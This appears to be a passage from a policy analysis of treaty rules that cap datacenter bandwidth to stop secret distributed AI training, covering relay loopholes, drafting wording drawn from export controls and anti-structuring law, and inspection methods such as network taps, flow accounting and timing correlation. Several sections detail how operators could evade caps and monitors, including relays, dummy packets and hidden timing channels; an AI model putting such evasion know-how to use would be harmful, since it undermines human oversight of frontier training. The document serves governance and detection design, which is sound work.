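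Nobody has built or attacked the system yet. Lucid produced the estimates with an AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude. The formulas are simple enough to check by hand, and the arithmetic above is consistent. The remaining uncertainty is whether a developer would be limited to the training methods that Lucid considered.

The claim also doesn't cover the running example. By Lucid's accounting, training a model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 8 terabytes of memory, which fits in one pod. Every pod can then hold a complete copy and use any part of the shared update, so random routing no longer wastes most deliveries and only the bandwidth limit remains. Synchronizing 2,778 pods every 100 steps would take 16,000 seconds for each 1,000 seconds of computing, a sixteenfold slowdown. The model would also learn less efficiently with so many copies, but a determined developer might accept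 that. Lucid acknowledges that models small enough for one pod are outside the design's scope.

The design also burdens honest operators. Pods can only answer requests, so web searches and other tools have to run elsewhere and return their results as new requests. Each request also has to include the whole conversation, because the next pod won't have a copy. More importantly, the design hinders large training runs inside a single site as much as between sites. It therefore suits an agreement that pauses the training of larger models, but not one that permits training up to a ceiling at each site.

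### Four remedies on the same cases

Besides using site totals or rack limits, an agreement could replace the pairwise cap by giving each site one allowance for traffic with users and a separate, smaller one for traffic with other datacenters. It could also keep the pairwise cap but count data sent from A to B through a relay against the limit for A and B.

In the first of three cases, A and B have 20 relays. In the second, the operator divides the same 200,000 chips among 50 sites of 4,000 chips each. In the third, a site with 100,000 chips generates video for 200,000 people at 5 megabits per second each, or 1 terabit per second in total. Every limit is 1 gigabit per second in each direction, except the separate allowance for users, which is large enough for the video. The training sites exchange 1-terabyte updates every 100 steps.

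| Rule | A and B with 20 relays | 50 small sites | Site serving video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cap alone | Full speed | Full speed | Unaffected |
| Site total | 1/8 of full speed | 1/16 | Blocked |
| Limit on each rack | 1/16 | 1/16 | Fits |
| Separate allowances | 1/8, if no relay passes as a user | 1/16, on the same condition | Fits |
| Forwarded traffic charged to the original pair | 1/8, if every relay reports | Full speed | Unaffected |

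The speeds don't account for the learning lost when many model copies synchronize rarely, and they are calculated for ordinary all-reduce. A relay that adds updates together would raise each speed of 1/16 to 1/8.

A limit on each site's total traffic is the only one of these rules that controls both training cases without identifying users, inspecting racks or relying on relays to report. It is weaker against small sites, because the 50 sites running at 1/16 of full speed still do about three times as much work together as one could alone. This is easy to correct by making the allowance proportional to the number of chips. Each site then gets 40 megabits per second, and together they do about an eighth of what one could do alone.

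The video site is harder to accommodate. Raising its total to 1 terabit per second would let two such sites synchronize at every training step while running at more than 60 percent of full speed. A low limit on incoming traffic would prevent this, and the site could still operate because prompts for videos are short. That limit wouldn't suit a site that also receives video from its users.

Separate allowances deal with this better if the inspector can tell users from datacenters. Companies already divide a site's allowance by destination for their own purposes. *Network Entitlement* (Ahuja, Dangui and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Meta that gives each service a quota for the traffic leaving a region. In the paper's example, a service may send 900 gigabits per second from one region to four others. Meta splits this into 400 shared by two of the destinations and 500 shared by the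 other two, which halves the capacity it has to reserve.

Meta had run the system for more than two years on roughly 100 terabits per second of traffic. This is good evidence that a company can meter traffic against quotas on a very large network, but weaker evidence that the same method would work for a treaty, because Meta's own servers label the traffic and Meta has no reason to deceive itself. The system also does not normally block traffic over the quota, but gives it the lowest priority when the network is congested.

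Under a treaty, an operator would have a reason to disguise relays as users. Limiting each user to 10 megabits per second would help a little, but 800 rented machines posing as users could still carry the 8 gigabits per second that A and B need.

Counting forwarded traffic toward the original pair's cap fails more easily. In the first case, seven relays that don't report are enough to restore full speed. In the second, the 50 sites have 1,225 direct links and don't need to forward anything, so the rule has no effect. It is also unclear which pair's cap the traffic should count toward when a relay adds updates from many sites and sends each site the total.

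A drafter can cap both a site's total traffic (E) and the traffic between each pair of sites (c). *Shortest Path versus Multi-Hub Routing in Networks with Uncertain Demand* (2015) uses this combination, called a capped hose, to plan networks. With k relays, sites A and B could then exchange the lesser of (k + 1)c and E. If c is 1 gigabit per second and E is 67, which Lucid estimates is enough to serve text customers, A and B can't synchronize at every step at more than about 4 percent of full speed, however many relays they use. Seven relays would still let them synchronize every 100 steps. Preventing that requires either a much lower total or a reliable way to distinguish users from relays.

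## Whose link is it: writing a rule that covers intermediaries

Suppose one fibre joins sites A and B and carries 16 wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second each, and a treaty caps each link at 100 gigabits per second. If each wavelength is a link, the operator complies, and the sites can still synchronize at every step without a relay. If the fibre is the link, it carries 16 times the cap. The treaty's drafters have to choose between these definitions before they address relays. They then have to decide whose sites count, whether a connection through a third party counts, and whether the connection's purpose matters.

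Export controls are a good source of wording, because governments have long worried that buyers would link small computers into a large one.

### What counts as a link

In 2001, the US list of goods that need an export licence measured connections in two ways. Category 4, its chapter on computers, had an entry for equipment that connects computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes (10 gigabits) per second. The entry gave no method for adding up several connections. A separate entry covered circuit boards designed to combine processors if the "sum of maximum data rates on all channels" exceeded 40 million bytes per second. A manufacturer couldn't get under that second limit by dividing the traffic among more channels, because it applied to the sum.

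European and British lists later settled the ambiguity in the interconnect entry in the exporter's favour by controlling such equipment only above 2 gigabytes per second "per link" in one direction. If a treaty applied the same per-link threshold to traffic between sites, each link could carry 16 gigabits per second, and 100 parallel links between A and B could carry the full 1.6 terabits per second.

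The US chip rule of October 2022 restricted powerful chips whose total transfer rate, added up over all inputs and outputs and in both directions, reached 600 gigabytes per second. Spreading the data over more ports didn't avoid the limit, so Nvidia lowered the total and sold China a version of its A100 chip that ran at 400. A drafter also has to specify whether a limit counts one direction or both, because a connection that carries 300 gigabytes per second each way reaches a two-way limit of 600 but only half of a one-way limit of 600.

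A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs US export licensing, replaced these criteria, explaining that it had learned of other chips that were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. The new thresholds leave out the transfer rate, although one of the agency's replies to commenters in the same document still describes it as part of the revised rule. They use a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is performance divided by chip area. A chip is in the most restricted class if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the performance density is at least 5.92.

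The bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one, because cutting a large chip into four leaves the density unchanged. A bandwidth allowance per AI chip works the same way for datacenters.

The same agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had already considered formulas that used interconnect bandwidth when it revised its measure of computer performance in 2006. It reported that the alternatives it considered, including these formulas, either "raised definitional problems" or required more confidential data from manufacturers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). These difficulties are smaller for a few large datacenters, where an inspector can count the ports and read the speed of each one without asking the manufacturer for confidential data.

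The safest definition treats everything that runs directly between two covered sites as one link, whether the operator owns the fibre, leases a wavelength or buys a service from a carrier. A cap on each logical connection would be useless, because software can open thousands of connections over one port.

Exemptions matter as much as definitions. The 2001 interconnect entry excluded "network access controllers", which included ordinary local network interfaces. Computers that performed telecommunications functions also had to meet the separate rules for telecommunications equipment. In 2023, the bureau told a commenter that it had not intended its chip controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. That exclusion makes sense in a rule about computers, but in a rule about traffic it would exempt most of the equipment in a relay.

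### Who has to own the ends

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report large AI computing clusters to the government. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules a year later (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to report if it was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above certain thresholds. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

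President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A further order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The revoked order's wording is still useful to a drafter, partly because of its gaps.

One gap arises when different companies own site A and site B, because neither company possesses the pair, and a developer who rents both sites may not possess either. The proposal covered companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, but didn't mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under foreign law. A US company could therefore plausibly have put one of the two sites in a subsidiary abroad and left it out of its report.

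The 2023 chip rule handles subsidiaries better. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in datacenters outside China. It therefore extended some restrictions to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. But when a commenter pointed out that Chinese customers could rent computing power abroad, the bureau said it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

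A treaty should define "control" to include renting a site and directing its work, as well as owning it. With company records and rental contracts, control is usually easier to prove than intent. But common control is a poor test for relays, because the carriers and exchanges that are easiest to use as relays belong to neither the developer nor the owner of the site. The test is more useful for deciding when several small sites should count as one large one.

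A cap on a covered site's total traffic mostly avoids the question of whose link it is, because the cap applies to the site regardless of who owns the cables or rents the chips.

### When a connection through others counts

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) was unusual in explicitly covering indirect connections. Under its interim criteria for a large cluster (quoted in Baxtel's *Biden orders companies to report large compute deployments to US gov*), the machines had to be in a single datacenter, "transitively connected" by datacenter networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

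Connections are transitive if a link from A to R and another from R to B also connect A to B. But the order applied this word only inside one datacenter, so two sites could never be one cluster. The US definition of a supercomputer has a similar limit, since it counts only the computing power within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The European and British lists also keep linked sites separate, because exporters who add up the performance of several processors must leave out combinations joined only by local or wide area networks.

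The 2024 proposal dropped the single-datacenter condition and, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted, raised the speed to 300 gigabits per second. A site with 40,000 H100 chips can perform about 0.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the chips' 8-bit speed, which is below the threshold. Two such sites together can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰, which is above it.

If one relay has a 400-gigabit-per-second link to each site, the two sites are transitively connected and count as one cluster. If they instead use a direct link and 15 relays, with every link at 100 gigabits per second, they can exchange four times as much data but still count as separate clusters, because no link exceeds 300 gigabits per second. An operator could also argue that a long-distance carrier isn't "data center networking", a phrase the proposal kept in the text of the regulation.

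Two sites are transitively connected above a given speed if every cut between them includes at least one link faster than that speed. Their reachable bandwidth exceeds that speed if the links in every cut add up to more than it. The drafter therefore only has to replace the speed of the fastest link in each cut with the combined speed of all the links in the cut. The new test covers every pair that the old one did, because a chain of fast links can carry more than the given speed by itself. It also covers pairs connected by slow links that together exceed that speed.

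The new test still sorts sites into clusters that don't overlap. If A can exchange more than 300 gigabits per second with B, and B can exchange more than 300 with C, then A can exchange more than 300 with C. Any cut that separates A from C leaves B on one side, so it also separates B from either A or C and must have a capacity above 300.

But both tests cover far too much if they count what a network could carry. Two rival companies may each have a 400-gigabit port at the same internet exchange and never send each other anything. They are still transitively connected above 300 gigabits per second, and their reachable bandwidth is also above 300 unless the exchange is a bottleneck. Large datacenters around the world could end up in one cluster this way. A definition that follows every route therefore needs another criterion, such as measured traffic, common control or purpose, to separate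 datacenters that work together from unrelated ones.

### The MIRI definition

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines several of these elements. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That is 15,840 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of three conditions holds:

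1. They are physically in the same place.
2. Their "inter-node aggregate bandwidth", meaning the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines, is above 25 gigabits per second.
3. They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The examples include one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, and every supercomputer.

The network conditions make little difference to sites as large as A and B, because each has far more than 16 H100s and must accept monitoring anyway. They matter for machines small enough to escape registration. Suppose two machines in different cities have exactly 16 H100-equivalents each. A 10-gigabit-per-second link joins them directly, and each of two relays has a 10-gigabit-per-second link to each machine.

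The bandwidth between the machines is 10 gigabits per second if only the direct link counts, which is below the limit. It is 30 if the measure is the most they can exchange over all routes, and 50 if the relays are also machines and every link counts separately. With only one relay, the three figures are 10, 20 and 30. The definition doesn't indicate which figure to use, and in both cases the choice decides whether the operator has to register.

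A definition that adds up bandwidth can also cover unrelated people. If 26 people each own one H100 and have a 1 gigabit per second internet connection, together they have more than 16 H100s and 26 gigabits per second of bandwidth. Under a literal reading of the definition, they own a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this. They chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. That reasoning is about the speed of a single connection, but the definition adds the speeds of all the connections together.

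Reachable bandwidth would work better here. With the same limit of 25 gigabits per second, it would cover the two machines that can exchange 30 with the help of two relays, but not the 26 hobbyists, who can each exchange only 1 with anyone else.

No speed limit in this range would cover machines that train together over ordinary internet connections, as in Rahman's simulations, so only the condition about performing workloads together covers them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this condition already prohibited distributed training but was hard to enforce. An operator could hide thousands of chips in small groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was part of anything larger.

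MIRI therefore amended the definition in April 2026. A cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The amendment matters most for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. For example, an operator could keep 50 of Nvidia's older 80-gigabyte A100 chips in an unregistered group under the original text, but can now keep at most 16. MIRI estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model would now cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many groups of chips.

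MIRI describes the loophole as closed, which seems too strong. The amendment leaves the network conditions unchanged, so an operator can still connect small groups through relays and dispute the sum. But it makes each group less useful and the whole operation larger, which gives inspectors more to find.

The treaty also prohibits countries from splitting up, hiding or reassigning chips to avoid registration, and from rotating unregistered chips among sites to defeat monitoring. It has no similar clause against splitting or rerouting traffic, but one would be easy to add. Countries must already update a register of their covered clusters, including the chips' interconnects, every 90 days, and a drafter could extend it to the connections that leave each site.

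### Whether purpose counts

Export controls often depend on what equipment is designed for. The 2001 entry covered only equipment "specially designed" to connect computers, and the European and British version covers only equipment specially designed to combine their performance. Such wording suits a custom-built interconnect but not a relay, because an unmodified router bought for customer traffic can forward model updates.

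Other rules depend on what the person involved knows. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security let exporters ship certain computers without a licence, unless they knew that the buyer would use them to build a system above the permitted performance. A similar rule here would apply to a carrier that knows its customer is using it to get around a cap.

MIRI's phrase about performing workloads together has no speed threshold, so it applies to relays, slow internet connections and even drives carried by courier. It is also so broad that two small clusters sharing the job of answering customers' questions arguably perform a workload together, although they exchange almost nothing. A narrower test would be whether the sites help train the same model. It would have to include sites that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

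Inspectors may be unable to prove the purpose of encrypted traffic. A treaty could address this by adapting an older export rule on rockets, which the Bureau of Industry and Security cites as a precedent. Under that rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will go into a rocket in certain countries but can't find out the rocket's range. The treaty could similarly require the operator of a covered site to get approval for any large flow of data whose final destination it can't establish. The burden would then fall on the operator, who chose the route, rather than on the inspector.

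### The same manoeuvre with cash, loans and phone calls

People have long divided or rerouted things to stay under a limit, and the laws against doing so differ in what the authorities have to prove.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Treasury regulations require a bank to add up the cash deposits made at all its branches in one business day if it knows that they are by or for the same person. No one has to prove why the customer made several deposits. But the bank can't add up deposits at other banks or on other days, so a separate law, section 5324 of title 31, makes it a crime to split transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the money is legal.

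In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to show only that the defendant was trying to avoid the report.

Both parts of the cash rules apply well to datacenter traffic. A site total is like the bank's daily total, since it counts everything at one place, whatever the reason. A ban on deliberate splitting would cover traffic that no single meter can add up, such as traffic spread over many small sites with different owners on paper.

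Tax law has dealt with intermediaries more directly. A foreign lender may owe 30 percent US tax on interest from an American borrower, while a lender in a country with a favourable tax treaty owes less or nothing. The first lender can therefore send the loan through a company in the treaty country. Under Treasury regulation 1.881-3, the tax authority can ignore that company and treat the interest as paid directly to the original lender if the arrangement reduces the tax and avoiding tax is one of its principal purposes. The company must also be related to the lender or the borrower, or it must be one that would not have taken part on substantially the same terms without the original lender's money.

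This is close to counting relayed traffic as traffic between the original two sites, but the test for unrelated companies would work badly for networks. A bank can lend its own money, so it makes sense to ask whether it would have made the loan anyway. A carrier has no data of its own to send to B, so every carrier would fail the test, innocent or not, and the whole case would depend on proving purpose.

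Telephone companies faced a similar problem with relayed international calls. Before competition brought prices down, the carrier that placed an international call paid the receiving carrier a per-minute rate agreed for that pair of countries. If the rate from country X to country Z was high, a carrier in X could send its calls through country Y and pay the lower rate from Y to Z, a practice called refile. The carrier in Z could collect the higher rate only if it could tell where a call had started.

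Regulators eventually reduced the incentive for refile, the practice of routing calls through a third country to get a lower rate. In 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission capped what American carriers could pay foreign carriers at 15 to 23 cents a minute, depending on the income of the country receiving the call. As rates on different routes converged, carriers had less to gain from refile. A cap on a site's total traffic similarly removes the gain from relaying.

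British Telecom restricted intermediary agencies that relayed telex messages between other countries more cheaply than the direct route. In 1982, the European Commission found that British Telecom had abused its dominant position by doing so, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1985. A treaty that required carriers to refuse relayed traffic might need an explicit exception from competition law.

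### Totals or purposes

The table compares five ways of writing the rule. Any threshold is 300 gigabits per second. In the first two cases, A and B use all the available capacity to train one model. In the third, two unrelated companies have 400-gigabit ports at the same exchange.

| Wording | One relay with links of 400 gigabits per second | Direct link and 15 relays, each link at 100 | Two unrelated datacenters at an exchange |
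|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link between two covered sites | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sites transitively connected | Covered | Not covered | Covered by mistake |
| Reachable bandwidth | Covered | Covered | Covered by mistake |
| Measured traffic of each site | Covered | Covered | Covered only if a site's own traffic is above 300 |
| Sites that train one model together | Covered, if inspectors can prove it | Covered, if inspectors can prove it | Not covered |

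A purpose test is the most accurate in theory but the hardest to apply between rivals. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China initially make up the council that runs the agreement, and its decisions require consensus. Either country could therefore block a finding that it had relayed traffic to evade a limit. A meter reading above a fixed number leaves less to argue about, and an operator can correct it without admitting wrongdoing.

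A cap on total traffic also limits honest operators, such as one whose site serves video. But the burden falls on the operators of covered sites, not on the carriers, who can keep forwarding whatever they receive.

A purpose test could burden carriers heavily if it applied to them. Logistics companies raised this problem with the US chip rules, which also restrict Americans who help ship certain items to Chinese chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that, for these companies, the rules prohibited delivering the item or authorizing its delivery, and it exempted clerical work. This approach would do little to protect a network carrier, whose whole business is delivery. Carriers would need stronger protection, such as liability only when they know that a customer is evading the limit.

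A drafter could combine the two approaches in five clauses:

1. All data that enters or leaves a covered site counts toward its limit, in each direction, whatever the medium, the route, the owner of the connection or the purpose.
2. All direct connections between two covered sites count as one link.
3. Sites that one party owns, rents or directs count together when deciding whether they are covered, and each site's allowance depends on its number of chips.
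4. No one may divide sites, reassign chips or reroute traffic in order to exceed a limit.
5. A carrier is liable only if it knows that it is helping someone break the fourth clause.

The first clause covers both relayed cases in the table without proof of intent. The second prevents the operator from multiplying a pairwise cap with parallel fibres, so it matters only if the agreement also keeps such a cap. The third covers a developer that rents 50 small sites in its own name, but not one that rents them through 50 companies with no visible connection. Inspectors would need the fourth clause and evidence of what the sites were doing together to cover that case.

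The numerical limits should go in an annex that officials can change quickly, because better compression could make a safe limit too high within months. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A bandwidth limit could use the same procedure, although operators would need some notice before a cut, since their customers depend on the same connections.

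## How an inspector could recognize relayed traffic

An inspector would need quite different evidence to show that site A's total traffic is within its limit, that an intermediary is forwarding A's data to B, and that the forwarded data helps A and B train one model.

| Claim | What the inspector has to observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The site is within its total | How many bytes cross the site's boundary | Finding every cable |
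| An intermediary is forwarding data from A to B | Traffic on both sides of the intermediary, or at both A and B | Innocent traffic can look the same |
| The forwarded data serves joint training | The data itself, or records of what the chips were doing | Encryption and trade secrets |

The site total is the easiest to check because the inspector only needs a counter on each of the site's connections and doesn't have to interpret the traffic. The other two claims matter if the agreement has only a pairwise cap, or if it bans deliberate rerouting.

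### A prototype with four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin described a small working version of such a counter, which they had used to measure training and serving traffic. Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team supervised the project. They used two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a 100-gigabit link. A program on each machine counted the bytes and packets it sent and received, and a central database collected the counts every 15 seconds. The system raised an alert if traffic stayed above 1 megabyte per second, or if a machine sent more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

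Training two language models produced average traffic of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with about 10 kilobytes per second for answering text questions. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the model through a server that the inspector trusts. They also point out that loading, unlike training, moves data in only one direction.

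They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps. Total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The system still flagged the run, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, at least 15,000 times the usual traffic for text. They used a basic version of DiLoCo and did not test one designed to stay under the limit.

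The hourly limit is stricter than the limit on speed, since 2 gigabytes an hour averages only 560 kilobytes per second. An image service that sent a steady 700 kilobytes per second would reach 2.5 gigabytes an hour and set off a false alarm.

### Would the prototype notice a relay?

In the last step of the proposed procedure, the inspector checks that traffic stays below the thresholds "across all node pairs". The prototype has only one pair of machines, so each machine's total equals the traffic between the pair. The two figures differ once a third machine can forward data.

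Suppose the operator repeats the DiLoCo run with relays, and the inspector applies the 2-gigabyte limit to each pair. The direct link and 49 relays could then carry 100 gigabytes in an hour without triggering an alert. The inspector would see 50 lightly used connections at each training machine.

If the limit applies to everything a machine sends, sending 100 gigabytes from one machine takes 50 hours, no matter how many relays there are. The prototype already keeps a running total of the bytes each machine has sent, so the procedure would only need to apply the limit to that total instead of to each pair of machines.

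A running total also works better than a speed limit for synchronization traffic. A short burst can fall between two 15-second readings without triggering the speed alert, but its bytes still count toward the hourly total.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version of the counter "trivially spoofable", because the inspected company runs it on its own machines and so controls both the measurement and the report. Their test results are therefore no evidence that the counter would work against an operator who tampers with it. The counter also ignores management networks and any other connection that the tests didn't use. The tests used four chips, far fewer than a commercial service would use, and left out research experiments and scientific computing.

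### Taps at the edge of a site

An inspector could get more reliable counts from a network tap, a separate device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. A few fibre connections carry all of a datacenter's external traffic, so taps on them can copy all of it, provided no other connection exists.

Network taps would be cheap compared with the datacenter. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates ordinary outside traffic at about 600 gigabits per second for a site with 200,000 Nvidia chips. Handling 100 times as much, to be safe, would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. xAI's Colossus 1 datacenter cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add about 0.01 percent. Tapping the connections inside a datacenter would cost more, at about 0.3 to 0.5 percent for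 the storage network and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for the optical links between chips.

The traffic estimate may be too high for a drafter to use in setting a site total. It works out to 300 gigabits per second for 100,000 chips, more than ten times Lucid's figure for outgoing text and about 37 times what A and B need to synchronize every 100 steps. It is so high because it assumes that every token travels in its own 250-byte message, nearly all of it formatting. An operator could put many tokens in one message, so a site doesn't need that much bandwidth to serve text.

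Taps can also help an inspector find out what the traffic was. In nacicankaya's design, each tap records the time and a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. The operator keeps the original data. The inspector later picks some fingerprints, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure group of computers. These computers check the data against what the operator declared and can rerun the work.

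The fingerprints at A and B will match if a relay forwards data unchanged, but not if it encrypts the data again. Even then, the operator still has to explain what the data was. An operator who declared a model update as answers to customers would be caught when the computers reran the requests and got different answers.

Stock exchanges already use this kind of equipment. The German exchange has installed dozens of devices that record trading traffic with precise timestamps, and regulators rely on such records to catch traders who hide what they are doing. The equipment is less well tested in AI datacenters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention prototypes by Ulyssean and Amodo, but nacicankaya lists pilots and a more rigorous analysis of possible attacks among the work still to be done.

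An operator could hide information in the timing or headers of permitted messages, which remains an open problem. nacicankaya estimates that about 100 bits per second could still be hidden if the taps clean up the headers, though nobody has tested this. At that rate, sending one 1-terabyte update would take about 2,500 years. Hidden messages are therefore a concern for an agreement that tries to control what a site computes, but they are too slow to synchronize a large model.

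### Comparing what enters a relay with what leaves it

If the only limit is a pairwise cap, an inspector has to look for relays. The simplest test is flow accounting, which compares how much data enters a suspected relay with how much leaves it. It relies on conservation of flow, the principle that a machine either absorbs an input or sends it on. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) examines an algorithm that uses this principle to find routers that discard data they should forward. An inspector would instead look for machines that forward almost all the data they receive.

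If A and B synchronize every 100 steps over a direct link and seven relays, each relay receives 125 gigabytes from A and sends 125 gigabytes to B every 1,000 seconds, and the same amount travels the other way. Incoming and outgoing traffic would be unlikely to match so closely at an ordinary datacenter that serves customers.

Many routers can already supply the data for this test. They keep flow records, which list who sent how much to whom and when. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) sets out a standard format for exporting these records. Network operators have long used them to catch unauthorized forwarding. *Some abuse detection hacks* (Freedman, 1998), a post to other operators, gives a one-line search for traffic that enters and leaves a router through the same port, which can reveal that another network is sending its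 traffic through yours without permission.

That search works when the router forwards each packet with its original addresses. A relay can instead end A's connection and open a new one to B. The records then show two separate connections, which the inspector can link only by their sizes and times.

A match between incoming and outgoing volumes is weak evidence of relaying if the intermediary normally forwards traffic. More than half of the traffic at an average cloud region passes through to other destinations, and a carrier forwards nearly everything it receives. The inspector would have to match A's traffic to B's within a much larger flow, and the carrier may be in a country that never signed the agreement.

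A relay can also send out much more than it receives. In the Covenant-72B run, up to 19 participants downloaded each update that Cloudflare stored, so Cloudflare could send 19 times as much as it received. A relay that adds updates together can send the same volume it receives, even though it has changed all the data. An inspector can treat matching volumes as a reason to look closer, but can't rule out relaying when they differ.

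### Linking two connections by their timing

Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Intruders often hide their location by logging in through a chain of intermediate computers, which researchers call stepping stones. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, so a monitor has to compare the sizes, number and timing of packets on different connections. *Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (2012) notes that padding, retransmission and uneven delays change these too from one connection to the next.

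Zhang and Paxson, in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, published an early method in 2000 that uses only timing. It works as follows:

1. The monitor treats a connection as idle once it has carried no new data for half a second.
2. When two connections become active again within 80 milliseconds of each other, the monitor counts a coincidence.
3. If coincidences make up at least 30 percent of the idle periods on the connection that has fewer of them, the monitor flags the pair. Further checks remove pairs that coincide only by chance.

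A method that detects relayed traffic by its timing was tested on a day of remote logins at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with 3,831 connections. Comparing the connections' contents had turned up 23 stepping-stone pairs, in which one connection relays the other's traffic. The timing method found 21 of them and raised no false alarms. The two it missed lasted less than 35 seconds each.

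The University of California at Berkeley had more than 100 stepping stones a day, nearly all of them legitimate. Some users logged in through a Berkeley computer because another machine trusted it, and others out of habit. Finding a relay was easier than deciding whether it was allowed, and a treaty inspector would face the same difficulty on a larger scale with cloud regions and carriers.

The method also depends on pauses, which people create when they stop typing. Synchronization traffic has clear pauses if the connection is much faster than it needs to be. But under a tight cap, A and B may need the whole 1,000 seconds between exchanges to send each update, which would leave no pauses to compare. For steady traffic, Zhang and Paxson suggest checking whether two connections run at similar rates, which again means comparing volumes.

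Newer methods use machine learning and are much more accurate. In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) trained a neural network to link the two sides of a relayed connection. For common types of traffic, the network found over 99 percent of true pairs while wrongly flagging one unrelated pair in 1,000.

Even this error rate can be too high, because real pairs are rare. Mathews and colleagues give the example of a network with a million possible pairs an hour, ten of them real. A method that wrongly flags 1 percent of pairs would raise about 10,000 false alarms an hour. A method that wrongly flags 0.1 percent would still raise about 1,000, or 100 for every real pair.

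An inspector of AI datacenters has an easier task, because only large flows matter. Comparing the 50 largest connections at A with the 50 largest at B gives 2,500 pairs. If the same error rate applied, two or three would be false alarms, few enough to investigate by hand. That rate may not apply, because the training and test data were simulations based on remote logins, not bulk transfers. The trained network also became much less accurate when the researchers added modest random delays.

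### What timing can never reveal

All timing methods have proven limits against an operator who tries to hide relaying. *Detection of information flows* (He and Tong, 2008) analyzes relays that mix real packets with dummy ones. If the share of dummy packets is below a certain threshold, an inspector can make the detection error rate as low as they like by monitoring the traffic for long enough. Above that threshold, the operator can make the traffic look exactly like two unrelated connections. The amount of real data that can be hidden this way falls as the number of relays in a row grows, but that doesn't help an inspector much when each route has only one relay.

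The share of traffic an operator can relay without packet timing revealing it depends on how long the data can wait. *The Embedding Capacity of Information Flows Under Renewal Traffic* (Marano, Matta and colleagues, 2011) showed that this share approaches 100 percent as the packet rate multiplied by the longest acceptable delay increases. A login session sends few packets and tolerates little delay. By contrast, a 100-gigabit link can carry about 8 million full-size packets per second, and sites that synchronize every 1,000 seconds can wait a few seconds for data. In theory, relaying between datacenters is therefore far harder to detect from timing than the cases that security researchers usually study.

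Dummy packets don't help against a site total, since they use up the same allowance as real data.

An inspector could also test for a relay by interfering with the traffic. Zhang and Paxson suggest delaying one connection and seeing whether the delay shows up on the other. An inspector who controls the taps could slow A's outgoing traffic for several minutes and check whether traffic into B falls. A relay that has stored data in advance can hide the effect for a while, but A and B can't keep synchronizing if A's updates stop arriving. The test would disrupt A's customers, so it makes sense only when the inspector already has good reason for suspicion.

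### Showing that the traffic serves training

Even if an inspector proves that data travels from A to B through a relay, the data could be a backup, a database or a finished model. Transfers would be suspicious if they were equal in both directions, repeated at regular intervals and about as large as a model. But two datacenters that back each other up may also exchange a lot of data on a schedule, and training methods that send one part of the model at a time produce a smoother pattern.

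The best evidence is inside the sites. In standard DiLoCo, A and B have identical parameters after each exchange, and taps on their storage networks could record fingerprints of the copies they save. One matching copy might be a finished model being sent to customers, but a long series of matching copies, each slightly different from the last, would be hard to explain except as joint training. The inspector would see these matches only if both sites saved their copies at the same point in training, and methods that synchronize the sites more loosely may never make the copies identical.

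This kind of inspection is much more intrusive than counting bytes, but a purpose test depends on it.

### Evidence from outside the network

Rahman rated six ways to catch or prevent secret distributed training on how well each would work against companies and other non-state groups, how well it would work against states, and how much it would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
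|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
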